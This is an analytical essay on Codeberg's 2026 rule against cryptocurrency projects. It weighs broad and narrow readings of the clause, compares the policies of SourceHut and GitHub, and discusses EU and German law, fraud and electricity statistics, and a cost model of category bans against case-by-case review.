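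The disclaimer is the only part of the plan that deals with reputation, and it could help considerably. If a promoter sent buyers to a Codeberg page as proof of a real product, they would see the warning. But the promoter could avoid this by linking directly to a downloadable file, and a warning on every cryptocurrency project does not help readers tell an honest wallet from a fake one. Members who think Codeberg should have no part in cryptocurrency would also remain dissatisfied, since their donations would still pay for some of the hosting.

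Even with declarations, Codeberg would still need a rule against fraud, because a swindler can tick the box truthfully and carry on. Honest programmers would still need to know what counts as related to cryptocurrency, and a wrong guess could now get the CBOR toolkit's developer permanently banned. That developer could declare the toolkit as a precaution, but it would then have a quota and a misleading label. This is milder than having to leave, but the plan would work better if Codeberg asked developers to correct honest mistakes before it punished anyone.

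Building a second tier would also take work. One supporter replied that Codeberg has no obligation to make sweeping changes to its infrastructure for projects it finds contrary to its mission. A reader who preferred the essay's approach suggested a simpler version, in which Codeberg could lower its existing storage quotas for these projects, switch off their free automated tests and add a banner. For cryptocurrency, the banner alone might be enough.

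### Running one's own forge

マリウス now plans to set up a personal host, as many supporters of the ban recommend. Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions* also encourages this, saying of Forgejo, "you can easily host it yourself!" The Slashdot commenter who had priced a rented server reported that Forgejo works even on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

Bitcoin programmers were already discussing leaving GitHub before Codeberg's vote. In June 2026, TheBlueMatt (2026) suggested in *Migrating Off GitHub* that Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, consider doing so. TheBlueMatt works on LDK, a toolkit for Bitcoin payments. GitHub had cut LDK off from its automated testing service in the middle of a release, for violations it would not specify. rust-bitcoin, a set of Bitcoin libraries, was already moving to its own Forgejo site, which LDK planned to share.

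Bitcoin Core member achow101 was more cautious, asking who would pay for a self-hosted site. He thought that keeping it open to everyone would effectively mean hiring a system administrator. Another member doubted that anyone would volunteer to run the machines needed for testing on Windows and macOS. TheBlueMatt replied that Bitcoin Core could share rust-bitcoin's site, and reported on 20 July that the move was going mostly well. The AI model Claude had written small patches for Forgejo in about half an hour each and repaired comments misplaced during the move, but the Windows and macOS tests were not yet running.

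Self-hosting is a good option for a group with an experienced administrator, and it is getting better as AI tools take over some of the maintenance. Someone working alone can also afford the server, but has to install security updates, keep backups and deal with spam. Even LDK's programmers planned to keep their GitHub repository so that people could still find the project and report bugs.

There are options between a private server and GitHub. One commenter mentioned Codefloe, another public site that runs Forgejo and seemed to have no rules about which technologies it accepts, but could not vouch for it. Someone who builds privacy tools for people at risk needs a trustworthy host more than a cheap one. On a rented server, the programmer may have to give the hosting company a name and a means of payment. The programmer also has to answer complaints and legal threats alone, whereas at Codeberg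 an association in Berlin stood between the programmer and whoever was complaining.

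## What the rule forbids

Codeberg's terms now forbid "Content that harms the reputation of Codeberg, such as cryptocurrency related projects", but they don't define "cryptocurrency related" or set a test for reputational harm. The rule could forbid every project related to cryptocurrency, or only projects that harm Codeberg's reputation, with cryptocurrency given as an example of a field where such projects occur. A legitimate Bitcoin wallet would be forbidden only under the first, broader reading.

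### Where the clause sits

Codeberg had added the cryptocurrency clause to its Terms of Use by 24 July 2026, when Posch linked to the change. It added the AI-code ban in a separate edit, as a numbered rule of its own. That rule forbids users to share projects that "mostly consist of" code from generative AI tools. It names two such tools and gives unclear copyright and the risk of harmful code as reasons. The cryptocurrency clause is a sentence fragment that depends on another rule, with no threshold like "mostly" and no reason beyond reputation.

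According to the commenter whose reading the Presidium endorsed, that other rule is the one against content "expressing hate or encouraging violence towards a person or group". Read literally, this would class cryptocurrency projects as hate speech, which nobody can have meant. More likely, the rule comes with a list of unwelcome content, and the clause was added to that list. The March 2026 sentence that Dr_Jeff recorded, on suspending accounts that harm the association, already referred to "the examples above".

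The clause's placement slightly supports the narrow reading. Lawyers often interpret an item in a list by the items around it, and "harms the reputation" appears next to hate and violence, which suggests it refers to serious misconduct rather than an unpopular subject. But the proposer may have put the clause there only for convenience.

### The broad reading

Most people in the thread took the clause for a ban on the whole field, with good reason. The proposal's title was "Disallow cryptocurrency projects", which is not part of the terms but is evidence of what the proposer wanted. Voters probably saw a similar heading, since the e-mail for the AI ballot put its question under "Disallow vibe-coded projects" (vibe-coding means letting an AI tool write the code with little checking). If so, a member who read only the heading was voting on the whole category.

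The site banner apparently gave the same impression. One critic posted a picture of it in the thread and argued that it presented cryptocurrency projects as a newly disallowed category rather than an example of reputational harm. Many users heard of the change through the banner, so it probably shaped their understanding more than the clause did.

The same critic pointed to SourceHut's terms, which Codeberg seemed to be using as a model. Those terms prohibit "content related to cryptocurrency or blockchain" technology, alongside malware and explicit sexual content, and attach no condition about reputation. But the comparison supports either reading of Codeberg's rule. If the proposer had SourceHut's rule in view, they could have copied its plain category ban, yet they chose milder wording. The difference may have been deliberate, or nobody may have noticed it. The proposer never explained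 it.

Another objection to the narrow reading is that a clause covering only scams and similar misconduct would add almost nothing, since Codeberg could already suspend any account used to harm it. People usually assume that a new rule is meant to change something, especially if members voted on it. Defenders of the narrow reading can only argue that the clause serves as a warning, which is a modest purpose for a proposal with such a sweeping title.

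### The narrow reading

The grammar of the clause is less decisive than either side claimed, because readers can interpret sentences with the same structure differently depending on what they already believe. The house rule "No food that makes people ill, such as raw chicken" bans all raw chicken, because its author evidently thinks raw chicken makes people ill. "No noise that disturbs the neighbours, such as music" still allows quiet music, because everyone knows that some music disturbs nobody. So a member who thinks all cryptocurrency projects are disreputable will read Codeberg's clause as banning them all, while a programmer who knows some harmless ones can read it as allowing those.

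In the copy of the thread at traeai, the endorsed commenter was more confident, writing that a project falls under the rule only if it harms Codeberg's reputation, for example by scamming people or "doing other shady stuff". The commenter said that reading the clause as a total ban would require "a lot of creativity and a complete lack of trust in Codeberg".

That is unfair to the people who read the clause broadly. Several of them had trusted Codeberg enough to move their work there. The supporter who was not yet a member trusted the association too, and was glad that cryptocurrency "has been banned". When someone pasted the comment into *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, the response was that the clause must be "extraordinarily poorly worded", since the narrow interpretation was "unambiguously not what the current text says". "Unambiguously" overstates it, but the broad reading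 is at least as natural as the narrow one.

The best support for the narrow reading comes from the Presidium, which referred people to the comment "concerning the interpretation of this amendment" when it locked the thread. The critic who had posted the banner then edited that post to apologise and accepted that the Presidium had confirmed the narrow reading, but still found it "truly bizarre" that anyone should have to dig through a thread to learn what a rule means.

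The Presidium's reference is the best available evidence of what moderators will do, because the Presidium carries out the assembly's decisions. It is weaker evidence of what the terms mean, because the assembly approves the terms and the Presidium pointed to someone else's interpretation instead of writing its own. A later Presidium could interpret the rule differently without changing its wording.

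The proposer had said that the Presidium or the executive board could make small clarifications after the vote. Adding "fraudulent" before "cryptocurrency" would have ended most of the argument, but it might not have counted as a small clarification. Members who thought they were voting to ban all cryptocurrency projects would have found that the rule banned only fraudulent ones, and they could fairly have asked for a new vote.

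The comment also includes a prediction that there would be no "purge". That prediction is based on how much work volunteers can do, not on what the rule permits, so it would no longer hold if Codeberg found more moderators. The Presidium cited the comment for its interpretation of the rule, and it is unclear whether the Presidium also meant to promise that there would be no purge.

Even under the narrow reading, someone would still have to decide what harms a reputation. One critic asked whether that would be "an opaque select committee" or corporate sponsors. Another person said the community would decide, and a third asked whether the community would then vote on every removal. The endorsed commenter came closest to answering, saying that "humans with brains" would decide project by project, presumably meaning the moderators.

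### A list with one example

The clause covers more than cryptocurrency on either reading. The proposer confirmed in the thread that "the whole spirit of the vote" made it a "not limited to" case, so content on any subject can break the rule if it harms Codeberg's reputation.

Some people found this more worrying than the part about cryptocurrency. One asked whether virtual-reality projects would be next. Another suggested that, given the trend, Codeberg should just list the kinds of project it still allows.

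The vote changed less than these fears suggest, since Codeberg's power to suspend accounts was already open-ended. The new clause does shift the emphasis from activities to content, so a repository can break the rule just by being hosted on Codeberg, whatever its owner does with it.

The programmer with the CBOR toolkit argued, half-jokingly, that the clause had damaged Codeberg's reputation and so should be banned under its own terms. A host's reputation differs between people who despise cryptocurrency and people who write privacy tools, and the clause does not specify whose opinion counts.

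### Seven projects under both readings

The rule's scope depends on how broadly the word "related" is read. The CBOR programmer listed software that the rule might cover: hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint; zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the evidence; tools for connecting computers directly to each other; and methods for getting a group of computers to agree on a shared record. Cryptocurrencies use all of these, and so do many other programs. The programmer concluded that the only safe assumption was that Codeberg opposed cryptography in general.

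Even a broad reading of the rule can't sensibly cover every project that shares techniques with cryptocurrencies, because Codeberg would then have to ban the software it runs on. Git, the program that keeps the change history of projects on Codeberg, gives each saved version a fingerprint and stores in it the fingerprint of the version before, much as a blockchain does. The most natural limit is purpose, so a project would count as "cryptocurrency related" if its main job is to issue, hold, move or trade a cryptocurrency.

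A harder case is secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. The owner of some bitcoins has a secret number k. Wallet software computes the public key kG, which is the sum of k copies of an agreed point G on the curve y² = x³ + 7, with all arithmetic done modulo a 256-bit prime. This takes a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method can recover k from kG in any useful time on today's computers. The owner can therefore publish the key and use signatures to prove knowledge of k without revealing it.

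One commenter noted that cryptocurrencies are almost the only users of the secp256k1 curve, though nothing in the curve itself is about money. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, uses a different curve, P-256, and so cannot sign a Bitcoin payment. The commenter added that Zig, which had recently moved to Codeberg, was practically the only programming language with secp256k1 in its standard library. Another critic joked that Codeberg should ban Zig because people use it to write software for Solana, a blockchain the critic blamed for most "rugpulls" (tokens whose creators run off with the buyers' money).

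The table uses the purpose test for the broad reading. For the narrow reading, it defines harm as fraud or similar misconduct, as the endorsed commenter did.

| Project | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A token built to defraud buyers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An honest Bitcoin wallet | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A library for the secp256k1 curve | Unclear: the mathematics is general, but nearly all its users are cryptocurrencies | Allowed |
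| The Zig language | Allowed: its purpose is general programming | Allowed |
| A student's blockchain exercise | Forbidden if it includes a currency, otherwise probably allowed | Allowed |
| A voting app with its own non-speculative currency | Forbidden | Allowed, if it works as its maker describes |
| A project that accepts cryptocurrency donations | Probably allowed, though Codeberg has stated no exception | Allowed |

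The outcomes in the narrow column would be the same under the terms that applied before the vote, so on that reading the new rule is again redundant. The column also makes the outcomes look clearer than they would be in practice. An honest Monero wallet, for example, cheats nobody, but a news report that an extortion gang recommends it to victims, with a link to its Codeberg page, could badly embarrass the association. The wallet would stay if "harm" means misconduct by the project, but moderators could remove it if "harm" means damage to Codeberg's name. The endorsed comment points towards misconduct, but the clause itself refers only to reputation.

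### How SourceHut and GitHub draw the line

SourceHut paired a broad rule with a published process for seeking exceptions. DeVault promised to use discretion and said people whose projects were free of the field's social problems could ask support for permission in advance or appeal a removal. Under that system, the voting app would be forbidden by default, but its maker would know where to make the case for it. At Codeberg, the maker had to do so in a public thread, which the Presidium locked without answering the maker's case.

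When a host uses discretion, users cannot know whether a project is allowed until they ask, which makes it hard to plan. One paying SourceHut customer was interested in audit logs that nobody can secretly alter and in digital identities that no central authority controls. Both can use blockchain-like records without involving any money. The customer recalled questioning the ban and being told, "it depends, what did you have in mind?"

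SourceHut also had a record of restraint. DeVault wrote in 2022 that it had only ever banned two real people, not counting bulk spam accounts, mining abuse and the like, and neither ban concerned cryptocurrency. In August 2026, SourceHut (2026) wrote about its AI rule that it treats most violations of its terms "with patience and understanding", and it set no firm deadline for affected projects to leave. It limited the rule to "original" content, so a programmer could still keep a copy of Linux on the site even though some Linux contributors use AI.

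In its FAQ, Codeberg invites projects with an unsuitable licence, for instance one chosen decades ago, to send a formal request for exemption. It could adapt this procedure for cryptocurrency projects, but there is no sign that it has done so.

GitHub allows cryptocurrency projects but restricts some behaviour around them. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid fraudulent content, mining on its machines, and using its servers to spread get-rich-quick schemes. They also forbid activity done for rewards such as tokens or "airdrops", which are free handouts of a currency. This rule is meant to prevent fake popularity, which a promoter can create by offering tokens to everyone who marks a project as a favourite.

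Of the seven projects in the table, only the fraudulent token clearly breaks GitHub's rules. The narrow reading gives the same result, but GitHub's rules are easier to apply, because it is simpler for a moderator to check whether a project hands out tokens for clicks than whether it harms a reputation. GitHub's rules would also catch some projects that the narrow reading might miss, such as an honest one that pays people in tokens to inflate its following.

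GitHub's rules are precise, but users can't always predict how it will enforce them. It keeps full discretion over how it responds to violations, as LDK's programmers found when they lost their automated tests. Users can request reinstatement through a form.

### What EU and German law require

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024 and sets duties for services that store other people's content. It probably covers Codeberg, even though the site is free and funded by donations and the act applies to services "normally provided for remuneration". The European Commission has placed Wikipedia, which is also free and funded by donations, in the act's strictest tier.

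Article 14 requires a host to state in its terms any restrictions on what users may store, in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". The host must also inform users of significant changes, which the banner presumably did. It must enforce its restrictions in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

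The reputation clause is weak on clarity because the Presidium's interpretation is in a locked thread, whereas Article 14 requires that information to be in the terms. The narrow reading is safer for Codeberg on proportionality, because moderators would act on what a project does rather than on its subject alone.

Article 17 requires a host that removes content or suspends an account to give the user a specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover what the host did, the facts it relied on, which term the content broke and why, and how the user can contest the decision. There are exceptions, such as for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. Under the broad reading, moderators could simply write that a project is a Bitcoin wallet. Under the narrow reading, they would have to explain how this particular wallet harms Codeberg. The act exempts small enterprises from running a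 formal internal complaints system, and Codeberg, which had two part-time employees in late 2025, would presumably qualify. Articles 14 and 17 contain no such exemption.

German law also has rules on standard terms, which one side writes in advance for use in many contracts. Under section 305c of the Civil Code, a clause does not become part of the contract if it is so unusual that the other side had no reason to expect it. Courts can consider where the clause appears, and a ban on wallets is unexpected in a rule on hate and violence. The banner makes it harder for existing users to claim surprise. Under the same section, doubts about a term's meaning are resolved against the party that imposed it. A user with a legitimate wallet could therefore argue that Codeberg must accept the narrow reading.

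Section 307 makes a term invalid if it unreasonably disadvantages the other side contrary to good faith, and a lack of clarity can be enough. German courts generally combine the two sections by first testing an ambiguous term on the reading least favourable to the user. If the term is invalid on that reading, the user need not obey it. Otherwise, the court applies the reading most favourable to the user. For Codeberg's clause, a judge would first ask whether a host may ban all cryptocurrency projects. If not, the clause would be invalid. Even if such a ban is allowed, the owner of an honest wallet would still benefit from the narrow reading.

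In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook may in principle forbid lawful posts, but it struck down the relevant terms because they did not commit Facebook to informing users of removals, giving reasons and letting them respond. A court might well give a small free host like Codeberg more latitude, since programmers can go elsewhere much more easily than Facebook users can.

All of this is inference from the general law. Neither マリウス nor anyone in the thread cited these provisions, and no ruling on Codeberg's clause has come to light. A lawsuit over a free repository would rarely be worth the expense, so the legal rules matter more as a drafting standard. Codeberg could come much closer to meeting that standard by moving the Presidium's interpretation into the terms.

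### From July to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of Codeberg removing a project under the cryptocurrency clause. There was also no sign of an amendment, or of an official clarification beyond the Presidium's message in the thread.

This fits the endorsed commenter's prediction that there would be no purge. Codeberg made a similar promise about the AI-code ban, writing that its moderators would not start by compiling an exhaustive list of repositories to remove, but it made no such promise about cryptocurrency. The silence is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because a swindler who loses a repository has little reason to complain in public, and the owner of a small honest project might leave quietly. Even the supporter who was not yet a member wanted more openness about moderation, and was unsure whether Codeberg kept a public log of its decisions.

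The best-documented departure is still Helium's, which Sudhanshu K reported on 22 August. The headline and summary mention both bans but not Helium's reasons for leaving, so they do not show whether it would have left over the cryptocurrency rule without the AI-code ban. Giving up duplicate repositories also disrupts a project little, since development continues at the main site.

The broad reading persists despite the Presidium's attempt to correct it. *Haskell on Codeberg*, for instance, warns about "crypto projects" without mentioning harm or reputation. A Haskell programmer with a non-fraudulent wallet who reads that warning will probably host the wallet elsewhere, so Codeberg's moderators will never have to decide whether it was allowed.

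## Whether the harm justifies singling out cryptocurrency

A rule against scams is easy to defend, and hardly anyone in the thread opposed one. But a ban on all cryptocurrency projects is justified only if cryptocurrency is unusually harmful, forges play some part in the harm, and reviewing projects one at a time is worse than refusing them all.

### Fraud and crime

The best-known fraud figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, most of them American. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in reported losses for 2025. Cryptocurrency was involved in 18% of complaints, but those complaints accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses, or about 54%, with an average loss of $62,604.

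The FBI counts a complaint as cryptocurrency-related if it contains "some reference to virtual currency". That includes complaints from someone who pays a fake computer technician in bitcoin, although the same scam works with gift cards. But about $7.3 billion of the losses came from investment fraud, where cryptocurrency is often the bait as well as the means of payment. Many victims never contact the FBI, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* (2026), so the true total is probably larger.

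The figures only partly fit DeVault's description of swindlers preying on people in economic hardship. People aged 60 and over suffered about half of the cryptocurrency investment losses for which victims gave their age, and 18,589 complainants lost more than $100,000 each across all types of cryptocurrency crime. Many victims evidently had savings. But poorer victims may lose smaller sums and report them less often, and the published tables don't include victims' incomes.

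These numbers measure how much fraud involves cryptocurrency. The share of cryptocurrency activity that is fraudulent matters more for a category ban, and it looks far smaller. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) estimates that criminals and sanctioned organisations received $158 billion in 2025, or 1.2% of the transaction volume it could attribute. TRM Labs is independent of Codeberg's dispute, but it sells blockchain-tracing services and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

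TRM Labs reached the $158 billion figure by adding the value of thefts by hackers to payments received by blockchain addresses it had linked to illicit groups. It left out addresses it could not identify and ordinary crimes whose proceeds were later converted into cryptocurrency. The total is therefore a minimum, and such minimums tend to be revised upward. TRM first put the figure for 2023 at $34.8 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* (2026), but raised it to $73.3 billion in its latest report.

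The percentage also depends on what the illicit money is compared with. Suppose someone withdraws $100 from an exchange and traders pass it around until the blockchain shows $1,000 of transfers. If $3 ends up with a swindler, that is 0.3% of the transfers but 3% of the money withdrawn. TRM Labs therefore also compared illicit receipts with the money leaving exchanges and similar services, and got 2.7%. Infosecurity Magazine had earlier reported TRM's figure for the illicit share of transaction volume as 1.5%, with the same $158 billion total.

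Chainalysis, another tracing company, found a similar share, less than 1%, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* (2026). Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, advises treating both companies' totals as a sign of direction rather than as definitive.

An older academic estimate, cited in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026), is much closer to DeVault's description. It found that half of all Bitcoin transactions between 2009 and 2017 were associated with illegal activity, although the share fell as more people adopted the currency. The estimate counts transactions on one network in its early years, so it does not contradict a figure of 1% or 2% by value across several networks in 2025.

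DeVault's claim that people mostly use cryptocurrency for crime therefore looks wrong for 2025, even if the true share is several times TRM's estimate. His claim about get-rich-quick schemes is harder to test. A token that enriches its creators and ruins its buyers may be legal, which would place it in the 98.8% of activity not counted as crime. A low crime rate therefore does not show that the remaining activity is of much benefit to anyone.

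### Electricity

Bitcoin mining uses a lot of electricity, and the amount is growing. Alexander Neumueller of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the university's business school, estimated it at about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, and The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reported his figures. The centre's estimate for June 2024 was 138 terawatt-hours. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025) puts that at about 0.5% of the world's consumption. Emissions grew more slowly, from about 40 to 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, because miners used more low-carbon power.

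The new figures are preliminary. They come largely from a survey of companies with a little over half of the network's computing power, and companies with cleaner electricity may be more willing to answer. Nobody can meter the whole network, so for its regular online index the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance works out which machines would be profitable to run. It then publishes a minimum, a maximum and a best guess for the network's electricity use, as its *Methodology* explains.

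Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency network, gave up mining on 15 September 2022. It now chooses among computer owners who put down a deposit of coins, which they can lose for cheating, rather than having their computers race to solve puzzles. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026) puts the network's consumption at 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, more than 99.9% below the level before the change. Bitcoin uses roughly 24,000 times as much.

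To estimate Ethereum's power use, researchers measured the power draw of 20 combinations of Ethereum software on two kinds of machine, a light home computer and a workstation. They weighted the results by where the network's machines run and got an average of about 105 watts per machine. Multiplying by the 8,522 machines they could find gives about 0.9 megawatts, drawn continuously.

DeVault announced SourceHut's ban about six weeks after Ethereum stopped using mining, so the environmental complaint was already out of date for one of the largest networks. However, he wrote only that cryptocurrency projects "often" encourage waste, which allows for exceptions. Codeberg's clause does not distinguish mining software from a wallet for a currency that nobody mines.

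van Rooyen (2026), in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, argues that AI already uses as much electricity as Bitcoin. That comparison uses the older Bitcoin figure of 138 terawatt-hours, and Bitcoin may use more than AI on the newer one. If electricity were the reason for the ban, Codeberg would need to explain why it accepts hand-written software for running AI models. Its AI rule concerns how programmers write their code, not how much electricity the finished program uses.

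### Who benefits

Evidence of benefit is harder to collect than evidence of fraud, because fraud victims can file complaints, while someone who successfully sends money to a parent abroad has no reason to report it.

TRM Labs describes cryptocurrency in Venezuela as a "pressure-release valve" in an economy where sanctions restrict access to banks. People use it for payments and remittances. This is useful evidence, from a company that studies crime, against the claim that the technology has almost no legitimate uses. But the same passage includes financial activity linked to the Venezuelan state, and TRM does not separate household use from government use.

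Inflation is another plausible reason to use cryptocurrency. USDT, the dollar token from the Russian example in the thread, is a stablecoin, a token that follows the value of an ordinary currency. For a family whose wages lose value every month, a dollar token may be the nearest thing to a dollar savings account. But the family may lose part of its savings in fees, and it has to trust the company behind the token, which can often freeze a wallet. Transaction totals don't show how common this use is, because a family's savings and a speculator's stake look much the same on a blockchain.

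Sanctioned governments also benefit. Fortune (2026) reported that Russia's ruble-backed token, A7A5, handled about $93 billion in less than a year. Iran's Revolutionary Guard and its allies used cryptocurrency for more than $2 billion of money laundering, illicit oil sales and arms purchases. Stablecoins, which might protect a family's savings, also accounted for 84% of illicit volume.

The crime figures may count some beneficial transactions. Nearly half of TRM Labs' $158 billion illicit total is A7A5 volume, and TRM notes that not all of it is sanctions evasion. Someone who buys medicine through a sanctioned Russian exchange could add to the total while harming nobody. The total has some use, but it is a poor measure of how much suffering cryptocurrency causes.

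### From a repository to a victim

A forge can contribute to this harm in several ways, and they call for different responses.

Most of the losses in the FBI's figures come from investment scams, which barely involve a forge. Typically, a stranger contacts the victim through a text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, and soon moves the conversation to a private messaging service. The victim joins a group of supposed experts, buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a fake trading site or app, which shows invented profits to encourage larger payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, and then disappear. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run many of these scams using trafficked people as forced labour.

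The victim may well use a legitimate wallet to pay. In that case the wallet does the same job as a banking app in a bank-transfer fraud, and removing its source code from Codeberg would not protect anyone. The scammers rely more on a convincing website and patient deception than on a public repository. Some could use a forge to distribute the fake app, but the FBI's description does not mention this.

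A fake wallet or other malicious program is different, because the repository itself can deliver the harm. The best evidence of this comes from GitHub. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) examined projects that appeared to have bought stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. By the time of the study, 90.42% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub. The researchers could no longer read the deleted code, so they looked for common words in the repositories' names. Most of the names suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, such as "Solana-Sniper-Bot". They concluded that most of the deleted projects were probably malware in disguise. Of the fake-star repositories still online in March 2025, about 30% were spam or active malware.

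This is good evidence that criminals use cryptocurrency as bait on code hosts, though the conclusion about the deleted projects relies on their names and on other reports of similar campaigns. It is weaker evidence for singling out cryptocurrency, because criminals also used pirated software and game cheats as bait. A ban on cryptocurrency projects would miss a fake game cheat that steals the keys to a wallet. A rule against malware would cover both fake cryptocurrency projects and fake game cheats, and would still allow legitimate wallet software.

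Losses of this kind seem comparatively small. The FBI attributes $15.7 million, or about 0.1%, of the cryptocurrency losses to malware. But it assigns each complaint only one crime type, so it may have counted some thefts by fake wallets as phishing ($111 million) or personal data breaches ($939 million). The three categories together make up about 9% of the cryptocurrency losses, and presumably only a fraction of those cases involved a forge.

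There is less evidence that promoters use repositories to make worthless tokens look respectable. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* mentions anecdotal reports that some projects buy stars to convince investors, but those stars were on GitHub, which has a far larger audience. How well the trick worked on Codeberg would depend on how many investors had heard of the site. Programmers respect it, but a retired person who meets a swindler on a dating app has probably never heard of it.

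Mining cryptocurrency on free test servers harms the host itself, and dealing with this abuse took up much of SourceHut's time. Limiting free computing time is a better defence than banning cryptocurrency projects, because it also stops people who waste that time on something else.

The case for action is strongest against malicious programs and promotional repositories, which are both frauds that moderators could remove under a conduct rule. People do much more harm with ordinary tools, but that harm happens outside Codeberg, which has little power over it.

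### What nobody has counted

There is no known count of the cryptocurrency projects on Codeberg, the complaints about them, or the scams that moderators have found there. The copy of the thread at traeai contains none of these figures. The proposal may have been based on experience that moderators never published. If so, it would help a great deal to have a short summary of how many cryptocurrency projects they removed in the year before the vote, what was wrong with them, and how long the work took.

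Codeberg could also estimate the rate of fraud by checking a random sample of cryptocurrency repositories. If moderators checked 200 and found 10 frauds, the best estimate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 9%. That would be precise enough to show whether frauds are a small minority or the majority. The check would miss well-hidden frauds, but so would any other method of enforcement.

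### An example with invented numbers

Suppose Codeberg hosts 1,000 cryptocurrency repositories, 50 of them fraudulent. The numbers in this example are invented, except for one FBI figure near the end.

A moderator needs six minutes to check whether a repository concerns cryptocurrency and whether anything in it seems suspicious. Checking all 1,000 takes 100 hours. The moderator misses five of the frauds because they are disguised as something else.

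Under a category ban, moderators remove everything they recognise as cryptocurrency, which is 45 frauds and all 950 legitimate projects. The narrow reading amounts to case-by-case review, in which moderators take a quick look and flag 140 repositories, 40 fraudulent and 100 legitimate. They then spend two hours on each flagged repository and remove 36 frauds and, by mistake, five legitimate projects.

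| | Category ban | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate projects removed | 950 | 5 |
| Frauds missed | 5 | 14 |
| Hours of moderation | 100 | 380 |

The ban catches nine more frauds and saves 280 hours, at the price of removing 945 more legitimate projects. To compare the two, everything has to be in one unit. Suppose that moving a project costs its owner and users 10 hours of work, and that missing a fraud does as much harm as wasting 100 hours. Then:

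total cost = 10 × legitimate projects removed + 100 × frauds missed + hours of moderation

The ban leads to 10,100 lost hours and the review to 1,830, so the review is much better. The table below shows which changes to a single number would make the ban the better option.

| Number changed | Value in the example | The ban is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving a legitimate project | 10 hours | below about 1¼ hours |
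| Harm from a missed fraud | 100 hours | above about 1,020 hours |
| Frauds per 1,000 repositories | 50 | above about 330 |
| Time to review a suspicious project | 2 hours | above about 61 hours |

Supporters' strongest argument is that projects can easily move elsewhere. Moving a student's abandoned exercise might take 20 minutes, but an active project with contributors, bug reports and automated tests would need far longer. Removal can also destroy work. TheBlueMatt described at least three or four newcomers whom GitHub banned immediately after they sent legitimate changes to the Bitcoin toolkit LDK. GitHub also deleted their proposed changes, so LDK's programmers could no longer get at the code. Codeberg could limit the disruption by giving owners notice and leaving a link to each project's new address.

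The harm from a missed fraud is harder to judge. At $30 an hour, the ban becomes worthwhile if each missed fraud does about $30,600 of harm that its removal would have prevented. That is roughly half the FBI's average loss per cryptocurrency complaint, so the ban would have to prevent one average loss for every two extra frauds it caught. This seems unlikely for a promotional repository, since the promoter can upload it to another site the same day. A fake wallet that many people are downloading could easily do more damage, but it is also the sort of fraud that moderators should review first.

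Moderation time matters less than the debate suggested. The endorsed commenter wrote that nobody has time for mass bans, and the same shortage would limit reviews. If volunteers had only 200 hours in all, they could take the quick look and then examine 50 of the 140 suspicious projects. If they chose those at random, they would catch about 13 frauds. The total would rise to roughly 3,900 hours, still well below that of the ban. The ban could also save little moderation time. If each of the 950 legitimate owners sent one complaint that took 15 minutes to answer, moderators would spend almost 340 hours on the ban, nearly as many as on the full review.

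The calculation leaves out Codeberg's reputation, which is the only ground the clause gives. A single fraud that made the news could cost the association more in lost donations than all its moderation, and so could hundreds of legitimate projects leaving in anger. Some people will also reject the whole method, either because they want every project judged on its merits or because they have seen a relative lose their savings and feel that hours of inconvenience can hardly be weighed against that.

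The threshold of 330 frauds per 1,000 can also be applied to smaller groups of projects. Cryptocurrency projects as a whole may fall well below it, but the bots in the GitHub study suggest that programs promising automatic trading profits may exceed it. That evidence is limited because the researchers looked only at projects that seemed to have bought stars. If a sample on Codeberg showed the same pattern, the association could ban such bots and still allow wallets, libraries and student exercises.

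## What a free-software host is for

Estimating the hours lost means counting the removal of a legitimate wallet as one harm among several. Some of the rule's opponents would object to weighing it at all, because they think a free-software host owes every lawful free program a place. Some supporters would also leave it out, because they think the wallet's programmer never had a claim on Codeberg's servers. Better fraud figures would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what people are entitled to expect from Codeberg.

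### A commons or a utility

On one view, Codeberg is a commons, meaning that its members look after it together and decide what it supports. One defender of the new rules compared it to a server they share with old school friends. Strangers can't use that server, and the defender saw no point in asking whether this is fair. Codeberg also calls itself "community-owned" in its introduction to the site, on the grounds that members take part in decisions and elect the people who run it.

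The other view is that Codeberg is infrastructure, more like a postal service. Programmers link to it, build on it and send their users there, so they need to know that it will treat projects consistently from year to year. They want it to accept lawful free software on equal terms, whatever its owners think of a project's subject.

Unlike the school friends, Codeberg invited the public. Its founders objected to GitHub partly because programmers depended on a platform they could not control. Codeberg account holders without a vote are in a similar position, although a vote costs only 24 euros a year. In its 2025 newsletter, Codeberg wrote that the annual assembly keeps the association's affairs "in the hands of its users", but this is true only of the users who join.

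Both sides can quote the same page of Codeberg's FAQ. Codeberg describes its infrastructure there as a common good and asks people not to waste it, but it also wants to give "every free/libre software project" equal chances and the resources it needs. These aims are reasonably compatible when only disk space and computing time are scarce, because any project can use those sparingly, but they conflict once members object to what a project is about.

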